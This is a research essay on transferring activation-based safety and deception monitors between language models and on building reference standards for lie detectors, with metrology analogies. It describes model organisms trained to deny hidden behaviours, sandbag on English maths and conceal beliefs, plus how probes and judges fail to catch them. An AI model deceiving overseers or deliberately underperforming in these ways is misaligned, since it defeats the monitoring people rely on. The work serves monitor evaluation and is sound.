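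AUROC can also hold steady while an old threshold stops giving the intended false-alarm rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem.

The effect of unwritten reasoning on these monitors remains untested. Alpman and Altun switched off the models' thinking mode and took each reading before the response began. If a model settled on a lie during later internal steps, that reading would come too early to detect it. A probe trained on a model that writes out its reasoning might also depend on signals in the written steps, which would be missing in a model that doesn't write them.

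### Rotating one model onto another

The failed probes regained most of their accuracy when Duan retrained them on the updated models. The models still represented the property, but in a direction that the old probes no longer matched. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations without any new labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

Two separately trained models need a larger correction. The usual method is orthogonal Procrustes, which looks for the rotation that best places one set of points on another:

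1. Run the same N anchor texts through both models and record one activation per text from each. Call them aᵢ in the first model and bᵢ in the second.
2. Centre each set by subtracting its average, so that both sets of points lie around zero.
3. Find the matrix R that brings the first set closest to the second without changing any lengths or angles.
4. Replace the probe's weights w with Rw, and use them on the second model's centred activations.

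Step 3 is the optimisation problem

minimise Σᵢ ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖² subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition RᵀR = I allows only rotations and reflections. Because R leaves lengths unchanged, expanding the square gives only one term that depends on R, namely −2 Σᵢ bᵢ·(Raᵢ). The best R therefore makes Σᵢ bᵢ·(Raᵢ) as large as possible. To find it, multiply every entry of bᵢ by every entry of aᵢ and add up the resulting tables over all the anchors:

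M = Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ.

The singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into M = UDVᵀ. The columns of V and U are matching directions in the two models, and the diagonal entries of D measure how strongly the anchors vary together along each pair. The solution is

R = UVᵀ.

The map R between the two models keeps the directions that match but discards how strongly they match. If the models have different widths, R is rectangular and preserves lengths and angles only within the subspace that the anchors span. With 600 centred anchors, that subspace has at most 599 dimensions.

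In a small example, three anchors have activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) in the first model and (5, 7), (4, 5) and (6, 3) in the second. The first model's activations already average (0, 0). The second model's average (5, 5), so centring changes them to (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2). The rows of M are then (−2, −2) and (8, 2), and UVᵀ is a quarter turn, which changes the probe weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

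Now take two new texts:

| Text | Activation in first model | Score there | Activation in second model | Old weights | Rotated weights, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 1) | 3 | (4, 8) | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless | (−3, 1) | −3 | (4, 2) | 4 | −3 |

The old weights don't separate the texts in the second model, while the rotated weights reproduce the original scores exactly. Real models don't match this well, because no rotation maps all of one model's anchors exactly onto the other's. The rotated probe is still as simple to use, because it is just one new list of weights. In Alpman and Altun's tests it took up 7 kilobytes. The angle-based method of Bakker and Louizos had to store 148 megabytes of anchor activations and read every layer.

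### Thirty pairs of models

Alpman and Altun formed their 30 ordered pairs from six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two from Alibaba's Qwen family, two from Google's Gemma 4 family, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B. The anchors were 600 sentences unrelated to safety, taken from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD.

The best results came from the mean-shift probe, which takes the difference between two average activations. The table gives median AUROCs for the first 12 pairs, which involve only Qwen and Gemma models. The last two columns give the share of a native probe's advantage over guessing that remained after transfer, for those pairs and for the 18 pairs that include Llama or OLMo.

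| Task | Native | Transferred | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, 18 further pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe or safe prompt (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard or easy mathematics problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True or false statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

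The first three tasks concern properties of the input, and the probes kept between 94% and 99.5% of their advantage on the first 12 pairs. The other 18 pairs gave similar figures, so the result probably does not depend on something specific to Qwen and Gemma.

The choice of probe mattered as much as the rotation. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, did as well as mean-shift on hh-rlhf, but its transferred probes scored 0.911 on XSTest and 0.705 on MATH-500. Logistic regression can give large weights to directions in which activations vary very little, if those directions help separate the training examples. These low-variation directions line up poorly between models, while the directions with the most variation lined up best in all 120 combinations of task and model pair.

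More training data can therefore make a transferred probe worse. Alpman and Altun trained a related type of probe, which also exploits low-variance directions, on 30 to 300 TruthfulQA examples. As the number of examples grew, the probe's AUROC on the source model rose from 0.826 to 0.889, but its AUROC after transfer fell from 0.719 to 0.625. A developer who tuned the probe on the source model alone would have seen only the improvement.

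Averaging the rotated probes from several families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap to native probes on the three tasks where that gap was large enough to matter. Replacing the SQuAD sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text hardly changed the four main results, but it raised the mean-shift probe's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.887 on an unfamiliar set of prompt injections (attempts to slip a model unauthorised instructions).

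An auditor might also want to move a probe through an intermediate model. Chaining two rotations fitted on separate sets of anchors typically kept 95.7% to 99.9% of what a single rotation achieved. The worst chain kept only 47.1%, so a good average doesn't guarantee that the transfer will work for a particular vendor.

Results were worse on 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens that contained hidden instructions. Among probes trained on short texts, transferred ones scored between 0.72 and 0.76 and native ones scored only 0.77, so most of the difficulty probably comes from the length of the documents and little from the change of model. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.84. The difference between transferred and native probes was larger when attackers could try 20 different endings for a prompt. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the transferred probe caught 50% of their attacks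 and a native one caught 83%.

Transferring a probe saves fewer labels than the percentages suggest. Alpman and Altun estimate that a transferred probe performs about as well as one trained directly on the new model with four or fewer labelled examples for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. An auditor who can obtain 60 reliable labels on the vendor's model has little reason to transfer a probe for any of these tasks.

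### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

A rotation can't stretch one direction and squeeze another, although two models may well differ in that way. Alpman and Altun still found that a rotation transferred monitors better than five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and neural networks. With 600 anchors, all five reproduced unseen anchor sentences more closely than the rotation did, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 against 0.60, but their median AUROCs over the four tasks were only 0.81 to 0.85, against 0.88 for the rotation. With 20,000 anchors, the four flexible maps still in the comparison again fit more closely but transferred less well.

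Ridge regression shows how this happens. It looks for any matrix W, here mapping the second model's activations to the first's, that solves

minimise Σᵢ ‖Wbᵢ − aᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖².

The second term penalises large entries to stop the map from fitting noise. This shrinks each direction by the factor s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the total squared spread of the anchors along it. With λ = 1, a direction with s² = 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with s² = 0.1 keeps 9%. This is reasonable for reproducing ordinary sentences, because a direction in which they hardly vary contributes little to the error.

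The property that an auditor cares about may lie in a direction along which the anchors vary little. Sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, for example, differ far more in subject and grammar than in how hard a mathematics problem they pose. In Alpman and Altun's 20,000 anchors, 97.3% of the variation lay in the top quarter of directions, but 39.6% of the native MATH-500 probe's squared weight lay outside that quarter, as did 19.6% of the TruthfulQA probe's. Ridge regression kept 88% of the size of the top quarter and 12% of the bottom quarter, while the rotation kept all directions at full size.

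Transfer damaged the probe's direction. Its average cosine with the native probe was 0.43 after rotation, and the flexible maps gave cosines between 0.07 and 0.14.

An auditor should therefore not accept a close match between anchors as proof that a monitor works on a new model. Bakker and Louizos had found that agreement between anchors barely predicted success with their angle-based method. In Alpman and Altun's result, a closer match even went with a worse monitor.

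### Probes that point in unrelated directions

The 2026 paper *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, by Subhadip Mitra, reports a result that seems to count against any common monitor. Mitra trained separate probes for harmful responses on a Mistral, a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Each probe separated its own training examples almost perfectly, but the absolute cosine between any two probes was below 0.02. Two random lists of 4,096 numbers have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0125, so the probes were nearly as unrelated as random lists would be.

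The finding is in doubt. Mitra called the comparison of four models suggestive, and in November 2026 added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, with no exception for the cosines.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, compared the directions for two value scales across three models, each with 4,096 numbers per activation. Four of the six cosine similarities between models were indistinguishable from chance. The one strong match, 0.296, was between two Russian fine-tuned models, and a common base model might explain it.

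How similar probe directions are in two models depends heavily on how much training history the models share. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.998 between probe directions at successive stages of post-training in two OLMo models. The cosine between these directions and the base model's was lower, at 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.

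Near-zero cosines show that copying weights from one family to another is useless, which agrees with the failure of raw probes between Llama and Mistral. But two models can still represent the property in the same way when the cosine is near zero. In the rotation example above, the old weights (1, 0) and the new weights (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, yet the two models have identical geometry and the transfer is perfect.

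Unrelated models look much more similar under a measure that ignores rotation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared seven models from several families using one such measure, centred kernel alignment. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores average over everything the models represent, so they can't establish that the models represent harm or deception similarly.

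A low cosine between two probes does not always mean that one will fail on the other's data, even within a single model, where no rotation is involved. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements mostly had cosines near zero. The probe trained on definitions still scored 0.99 on empirical claims, but the one trained on sycophancy scored only 0.60 on definitions.

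Two probes with very different weights can give similar scores because many directions in a model's activations hardly vary, so the weights there have almost no effect. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along two others, and that the three vary independently. Probes with weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of only 1/26, or 0.04, but their scores have a correlation of 0.998 because nearly all the variation in both comes from the first axis. In the paper's simulations, a cosine that accounts for the spread of the data explained at least 95.7% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with at most 55.3% for the ordinary cosine.

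*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares directions used to change a model's behaviour. Different methods produced these directions for the same purpose in the same model, and some pairs had comparable effects even though their cosine similarity was no larger than 0.04.

A near-zero cosine between two probes is not evidence that they detect the same thing in different coordinates. Mitra took the four successful probes as a sign that the signal for harmful responses is a structural feature of this kind of language model. But the cosine would also be close to zero if one probe responded to harmful content and another to a phrase common in the training examples. Transferring one probe to the other model and testing it on labelled cases can show whether the two detect the same thing. A transferred probe can work well even if its direction differs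 greatly from the native probe's. After rotation, the transferred MATH-500 probes had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the native ones but kept about 95% of the native advantage.

### Properties of the prompt and of the model

If a probe detects prompts that ask for help with a crime, the same labels are correct for every model, and moving the probe only requires finding the same property in the new model's activations. Other probes detect when a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Models differ in when they do this, so such a probe can fail even if the map between the models is perfect.

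When Alpman and Altun moved sycophancy probes between four Qwen and Gemma models, AUROC on 300 test prompts fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-shift probes.

The models often disagreed about when to give in. On prompts where the user contradicted the answer that both models in a pair would otherwise have given, the two behaved alike 70% of the time. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, since both models kept their answers on many prompts. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

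κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.26.

Suppose that models A and B each switch their answers on 30 of 100 prompts, and that 15 of those prompts are the same. They agree on 70 prompts, chance agreement is 58%, and κ is 0.29. Now suppose a monitor is trained on A and flags exactly the prompts on which A switches. Used on B, it would still flag the prompts it was trained to flag, but it would catch only 15 of B's 30 switches and raise 15 false alarms on the other 70 prompts. Its AUROC would fall from 1.0 to 0.64.

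Alpman and Altun separated this effect from the loss caused by the rotation. They took a probe's scores on its own model and checked them against the other model's behaviour, before moving the probe at all. These are the average AUROCs on the prompts where the user contradicted both models:

| Where the probe ran | Whose behaviour it had to predict | Mean-shift | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Source model | 0.913 | 0.907 |
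| Source model | Target model | 0.800 | 0.715 |
| Target model, after rotation | Target model | 0.798 | 0.527 |

Nearly all of the mean-shift probe's loss had already appeared in the second row. Rotation added only 0.002, so a better map would hardly have helped. The logistic probe's loss roughly doubled when it was moved, leaving it close to guessing. Over all 300 prompts, however, disagreement between the models accounted for only about 31% of the mean-shift probe's loss. These shares are very uncertain, and their exact size matters less than the finding that aligning the models' activations can't remove all of the loss.

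Probes for some kinds of behaviour transfer well, as Bakker and Louizos found with unsafe responses and with the option a model was about to choose. A likely reason for the safety result is that those probes read the response itself. Once a model has written dangerous instructions, any other model that reads them could also represent the danger in the text. The chosen option is similarly concrete, and the activation just before the answer has to contain it.

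Deception monitors are harder to transfer because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. The label depends on what the model represented as true and, on most definitions, on whether it was trying to mislead, and the text alone doesn't establish either. A probe trained on a model that lies to protect a persona might learn to recognise prompts that assign a persona. It would then raise false alarms on a second model that stays honest in such roles, and might miss that model's lies about unfinished work.

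Auditors also most need activation monitors for these properties, since a text classifier can already detect harmful requests. Auditors compare companies' models because the models may behave differently, but a transferred probe is least reliable where their behavior differs. In the worst case, the probe's score measures how closely a vendor's model resembles the one the regulator used to train the probe.

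Alpman and Altun conclude that behavioural monitors still need labels from the target model, and for deception those labels are especially hard to obtain.

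## Whether a reference standard for internal states exists

If auditors had a set of answers that everyone accepted as lies, they could check any company's deception monitor against it. Metrologists would call such a set a reference material. According to Welsh and colleagues, a reference material must be uniform and stable enough for its intended use, and a certified one also has a certificate stating its value, the uncertainty and the chain of calibrations behind it. Medical laboratories add commutability, meaning that tests respond to the material as they do to patients' samples.

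| Requirement | Standard for a blood test | Standard for a deception monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned value | The vial holds a stated amount of a hormone | Each answer has a label, "lie" or "honest", with evidence behind it |
| Uniformity | Every vial in the batch holds the same amount | Every answer labelled a lie is a lie of the stated kind |
| Stability | The amount doesn't change in storage | The labels stay correct when someone runs the model again |
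| Known uncertainty | The certificate gives a margin of error | The certificate says how many labels are probably wrong |
| Commutability | Tests respond to the vial as they do to patients' blood | Monitors respond to staged lies as they do to real ones |

Braga and Panteghini (2019) report in *Commutability of reference and control materials* that nobody checked the commutability of many older medical reference materials. The errors that followed suggest what could go wrong with a standard for deception.

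### How a shared standard can make laboratories disagree

Suppose two blood tests agree on patient samples, and both give 4.0 for one patient. On a reference material with an assigned value of 10, test A reads 10 but test B reads 8, because something in the material interferes with B. The maker of test B follows the rules and calibrates it by multiplying all its readings by 10/8. Test B now gives the right value for the reference material, but it gives 5.0 for the patient, so the calibration has made it disagree with test A.

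Researchers at Abbott Molecular caught this problem before calibrating the company's cytomegalovirus test. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* (Jones, Webb and colleagues, 2016) reports that, on a logarithmic scale, the test read 3.92 when the World Health Organization's reference virus was diluted in plasma and 3.50 when it was diluted in whole blood. Samples from 20 infected patients, diluted in the same two fluids, gave nearly the same readings in both. If Abbott had calibrated the test with the reference virus in whole blood, it would have reported about 2.5 times the actual amount of virus in patients' blood, so the company used plasma instead.

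Braga and Panteghini describe a study of 16 commercial tests for thyroid-stimulating hormone whose makers all claimed traceability to the same World Health Organization standard. The tests' results for 40 patient samples varied by 35%, which Braga and Panteghini attribute to the standard's lack of commutability. The documented link to a common standard had not made the results comparable, so doctors risked making wrong decisions.

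An error of this kind passes down the whole calibration chain. *Understanding and Implementing Commutability* (Miller, 2019) gives an example in which a reference material with a 15% bias distorts the manufacturer's working calibrator, then the calibrator it sells to laboratories, and finally a patient's result, which comes out as 73.9 instead of 64.3. Chemists can correct for a stable bias if they have another method that measures the material correctly, but no such method exists for deception.

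A material can also be commutable for one purpose but not another. The European reference material for blood proteins works for albumin but, according to two independent studies, not for ceruloplasmin, another protein in the same vial. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) stresses that commutability holds only for particular pairs of measurement methods. Similarly, a set of staged lies might be a fair test for one pair of monitors but misleading for another, or work for bluffing but not for omissions.

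To check whether a reference material is commutable, a laboratory usually measures it and about 20 patient samples with both tests. The laboratory then plots one test's results against the other's and sees whether the material falls within the range expected to contain 95% of patient samples. If the two tests agree poorly on patient samples, the range is wide and almost any material passes. A newer method sets the limit by medical need and allows a third verdict, "indeterminate".

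### Measuring something that has no unit

There is no natural amount of deception that could serve as a unit. Two 1 kg weights have a combined mass of 2 kg, but two small lies can't be combined into one lie twice the size. Whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes, which no instrument observes directly.

Medical laboratories often measure without a physical unit. The World Health Organization's cytomegalovirus standard contains 5 million international units per millilitre because the organisation assigned it that number. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* shows that a shared material can bring methods into closer agreement. Methods for measuring soluble transferrin receptor, a protein in the blood, initially differed by 1.6 to 8.1 mg/L on the same patient's sample. After manufacturers recalibrated them with a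 commutable material, they differed by 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L.

Laboratories can also use the average result from all available methods as the reference value. The international committee on thyroid tests did this for TSH with about 100 patient samples, leaving out the extreme results, according to *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)*, a review for the American Thyroid Association. If five tests read 3.0, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 and 5.0, dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the rest gives a consensus of 3.5. Using this value makes laboratories' results agree, but the value can still be wrong if most of the tests share an error.

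Even an arbitrary unit requires a uniform reference material. *Recent Insights into the Pathogenesis, Diagnostics, and Treatment of BK Virus Infections* explains that the World Health Organization's standard for BK virus turned out to include viruses missing parts of one gene region, so results depended on which region a test targeted.

A third option is to define the quantity by an agreed procedure, as with Rockwell hardness. Researchers who study lying in language models have begun to do this. MASK, for example, treats what a model says consistently without pressure as its belief, and labels a statement that contradicts it a lie. This gives every laboratory the same rule, but laboratories still lack the good supply of real samples that all the medical examples had. There is no stock of confirmed lies from deployed models, so researchers have to make their own.

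### Liars' Bench

The simplest way to produce a lie is to tell a model to lie about something it knows. Researchers can do this on any model with little effort. But some prompts, especially those that ask for role-play, may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives this as a reason to use prompted lies mainly for comparing detectors.

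Researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden behaviour and to deny it. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) includes both types. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

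A detector can score well on the same dataset from wording alone. Of the 139 lies from Llama, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated the 190 replies that consisted of exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. Directions derived from deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions on these replies. A direction based on which questions a model can answer separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Some signal beyond the wording therefore seems to exist, though not reliably in every model.

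The labels are also uncertain. Another part of Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question as a lie if the model answers correctly when nothing discourages it. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the official answers, and it disagreed with them for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If an official answer is wrong, a response that contradicts it may be true. The checking model also makes mistakes, so these figures are not exact error rates, but they show how much uncertainty a certificate for this dataset would have to state.

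### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty. The researchers instilled each behaviour by training on either example conversations or synthetic documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The 56 models cover every combination (14 × 2 × 2).

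Before the second stage, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of cases, and those trained on conversations did so in about 9%. The more effective method of discouraging confessions reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. All 56 models displayed their behaviours much more often than ordinary Llama, so the evidence for the assigned value is good if that value is a behaviour.

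AuditBench has weaker support as a reference for lying, because a denial is a lie only if the model knows it is false. Cooney and colleagues point out that nobody verified this for AuditBench. They also asked the unmodified Llama about four of the behaviours, which it had not been trained to have. It confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two unmodified Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues consider the 9% confession rate surprising evidence that a model can introspect. The two studies used different questions, but a 9% rate is hard to interpret if the unmodified Llama confesses this readily to things it doesn't do.

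The way researchers train a model organism also affects how easily others can detect its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools, and it found the behaviour much more often in models trained on documents than in those trained on conversations. Two organisms with the same label are therefore not interchangeable.

### Aletheia's Quest

Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University, ran a lie-detection competition in July 2026. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams prepared the data, and the final ranking used average AUROC on datasets that competitors never saw.

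One competitor, the research group EleutherAI, published the results of the organisers' basic detectors on the two practice datasets, Iris and Notus. The table gives AUROCs for a language model used as a judge and for two of the probes.

| Detector | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
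| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |

An auditor who tested the judge on Iris would probably approve it, but one who tested it on Notus would not. On Iris, the follow-up probe looks excellent with Qwen and useless with Nemotron. Because results on the two materials differ so much, somebody would have to establish which material resembles real lies.

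EleutherAI's own detector had average AUROCs of 0.926 without access to the models' internals and 0.945 with it. Most of its success came from fact-checking, in which a trusted model answered the question itself and then judged whether the suspect model's claims were false or misleading. EleutherAI questions how far this counts as lie detection, since fact-checking cannot reveal a belief that the model does not state. It would also tend to flag a model that is honestly mistaken. A detector can therefore do well on such data while measuring falsehood instead of deception.

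### "Did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues tried to fix the problem of unverified beliefs. To test for prompted lies, they compiled about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They ran this test, called Varied Deception, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

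They also trained organisms with seven hidden behaviours on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. This produced 13 usable organisms, because one of the 14 did not lie consistently enough. Four of the behaviours came from AuditBench. In two others, the model believes the user is male or female but denies knowing the user's gender. In the seventh, the model deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, but not in other languages.

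To make an organism, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and had the model answer about 2,000 questions under it. Another model tidied the transcripts, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original model on them without the prompt. The organisms learned to mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. For example, when one organism translates "I was very pleased" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes *contente*, the feminine form. When asked about the user's gender, it says it has no information.

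The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested whether the gender and mathematics organisms acted on their beliefs in unfamiliar tasks. The gender organisms did so in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. The male version from Liars' Bench assumed the user was male in only 49% of cases. An earlier organism that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was male in 23% of cases.

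The study compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe reads activations while the model gives its answer. It learns from statements that follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activation at the "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things and uses the logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
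- The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's written reasoning and its answer.

The researchers trained the first three separately for every model, including each organism, so differences between models' activations cannot explain the results. They set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

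| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two base models | 0.82 |

The first three rows are medians. The study's results for the two base models differ somewhat (0.88 and 0.93 for the Did-You-Lie probe, for instance), so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large either way. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, compared with 0.91 on prompted ones, so it scored many lies above honest answers. A better threshold would have recovered some of the loss.

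On prompted lies alone, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. A regulator who relied on Varied Deception could have concluded that lie detection was improving along with the models.

### A possible failure of commutability

One interpretation is that prompted lies are not commutable with trained ones, though Cooney and colleagues do not suggest this. The comparison with blood tests is fairly close. The probes were trained on prompted lies, much as a blood test takes its scale from a calibrator, and the organisms' lies correspond to the patient samples.

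Two detectors show a lack of commutability when the relation between their results changes from one kind of sample to another. A drop in accuracy alone isn't enough, since both could get worse by the same amount. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes performed about equally well on prompted lies, but the Did-You-Lie probe was 0.13 ahead on trained lies. An auditor who judged the probes equivalent from prompted lies would have been wrong about the organisms. The comparison with metrology is loose, because metrologists compare readings on individual samples and these figures are averages over many answers.

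A further experiment complicates this interpretation. Cooney and colleagues prompted the unmodified Qwen 3.5 model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, which reproduced the trained organism's behaviour without the training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still failed, scoring 0.50 and 0.51, probably because they cannot recognise this type of denial. Braga and Panteghini treat that as a separate fault, poor selectivity, which lies in the test and not in the reference material.

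The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted denials and did much worse on the trained organisms. Only the origin of the behaviour differed between the two, so this is the study's best evidence for a failure of commutability, although it comes from one behaviour on one base model.

The organisms are also imperfect stand-ins for the lying models that auditors care about. They learned from transcripts of a prompted model, so they may resemble prompted models more than they resemble one that developed a hidden goal in ordinary training.

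Auditors could test commutability more directly with the check that medical laboratories use, which doesn't require knowing the true values of the patient samples. They could run two monitors on a vendor's ordinary traffic and on a set of staged lies, then compare how the two scores are related in each, without knowing which real answers were lies. But if lies are rare in ordinary traffic, the relation there would mostly reflect honest answers. And if the two monitors agreed poorly, almost any reference material would pass.

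### Certifying a belief requires a lie detector

To certify an answer as a lie, someone has to establish that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity. A laboratory can certify only lies that some existing method can detect, so a reference collection would leave out the lies that are hardest to catch. Error rates measured on it would probably be too low.

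Their own study has this problem. They verified the models' beliefs from the same written reasoning that the judge reads. The judge's 0.82 therefore partly reflects how they selected the model organisms, as they acknowledge. A model that also kept its belief out of its written reasoning would not have qualified.

Chemists avoid a similar circularity by preparing their own standards. If they dissolve a weighed amount of a pure substance in a known volume of water, they know the concentration without measuring it. Training a belief into a model is a less certain form of preparation, because the model may not acquire the belief. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or it may learn to say so by reflex, without representing the claim as false.

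Behaviour in other tasks is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. A model that keeps choosing feminine forms in French is using information about the user's gender. But this doesn't prove that the belief is active when the model denies having it. Readings of the model's internals could in principle supply that evidence, but the tools that take those readings need validating too.

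A consensus of several detectors, like the one for TSH, would help only if the detectors made different mistakes. In this study, two of the four detectors were close to chance on trained lies, so averaging them with the others would mostly add noise.

The circularity is less of a problem if a regulator requires less of detectors. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", from a weak hope, that they will be one useful audit tool among many. They judge the strong hope to be far out of reach at present. For the weak hope, a reference model needs only a hidden behaviour that people can confirm by observation. For example, anyone can verify that the mathematics organism does worse in English than in other languages, whatever it believes. A monitor that reliably flagged such models would be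 useful even if nobody could say whether it was detecting lies or something correlated with lying.

### Who could keep reference models secret

Like any known test, a reference model loses value once developers can tune their monitors to it. Cooney and colleagues released their datasets, model organisms and trained detectors in June. EleutherAI included examples from *Did you lie?* and Liars' Bench in the collection it assembled during the competition to compare its detectors. By November, Al Zami and colleagues had trained a probe on 3,285 answers that the UK AI Security Institute had labelled. These are legitimate uses of public data, but they make the data less useful as a test. Laboratories use up a serum standard, and the European institute had to replace its protein material in 2008 after the original was no longer available. Copying a reference model's weights costs almost nothing,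 so the supply lasts, but the model becomes less secret with use.

Within weeks, the practice data in Aletheia's Quest was no longer a reliable way to compare detectors. Teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes, and by the second week EleutherAI had an AUROC of 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus. EleutherAI found that when scores were near the maximum, two submissions could differ by only a few thousandths on the leaderboard and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception.

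The organisers' final test is a better template. Competitors submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on hidden data in an environment they controlled. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already knows how to build model organisms, could run a permanent version of this test. A national metrology institute could too, if it hired people with the expertise. Either could publish its model organisms after retiring them, so that outsiders could check the labels for errors.

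A hidden organism based on Qwen could test a company's method for building monitors, but not the native probe that the company runs on its own model. To test that probe, someone has to train the hidden behaviour into the company's model. If the company did this itself, it would know the answer. Anthropic researchers made such an organism from Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and its hidden goal carried over to situations outside its training. Cooney and colleagues consider this one of the strongest verifications of belief so far. An outside institute could do the same only with permission to fine-tune the company's model in secret.

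Reference models also go out of date. Miller recommends rechecking commutability periodically, because both tests and materials change, and notes that laboratories don't currently do this. AI models change much faster than blood tests. Many existing organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks below a recent reasoning model from Qwen with only 2 billion parameters.

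## How monitors would be calibrated and their uncertainty stated

To interpret a monitor's score, an auditor needs calibration as well as reference items. JCGM defines calibration as two steps. For an activation monitor, the first step produces scores for answers that already have trusted labels. The second turns the score of an unlabelled answer into an alarm whose error rates the auditor knows.

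### A protocol in six steps

No regulator or standards body appears to have published a calibration procedure for activation monitors. The procedure below is a proposal that combines the rules accredited laboratories follow with what researchers have learned from testing probes.

1. Define the measurand. "Deception" is too vague, but an auditor can count the share of harmless coding conversations that set off the alarm. The draft fourth edition of the metrology vocabulary, JCGM (2023), has a separate chapter on nominal properties. The label on a single answer, "lie" or "honest", is one of these, while an error rate over many answers is a quantity.
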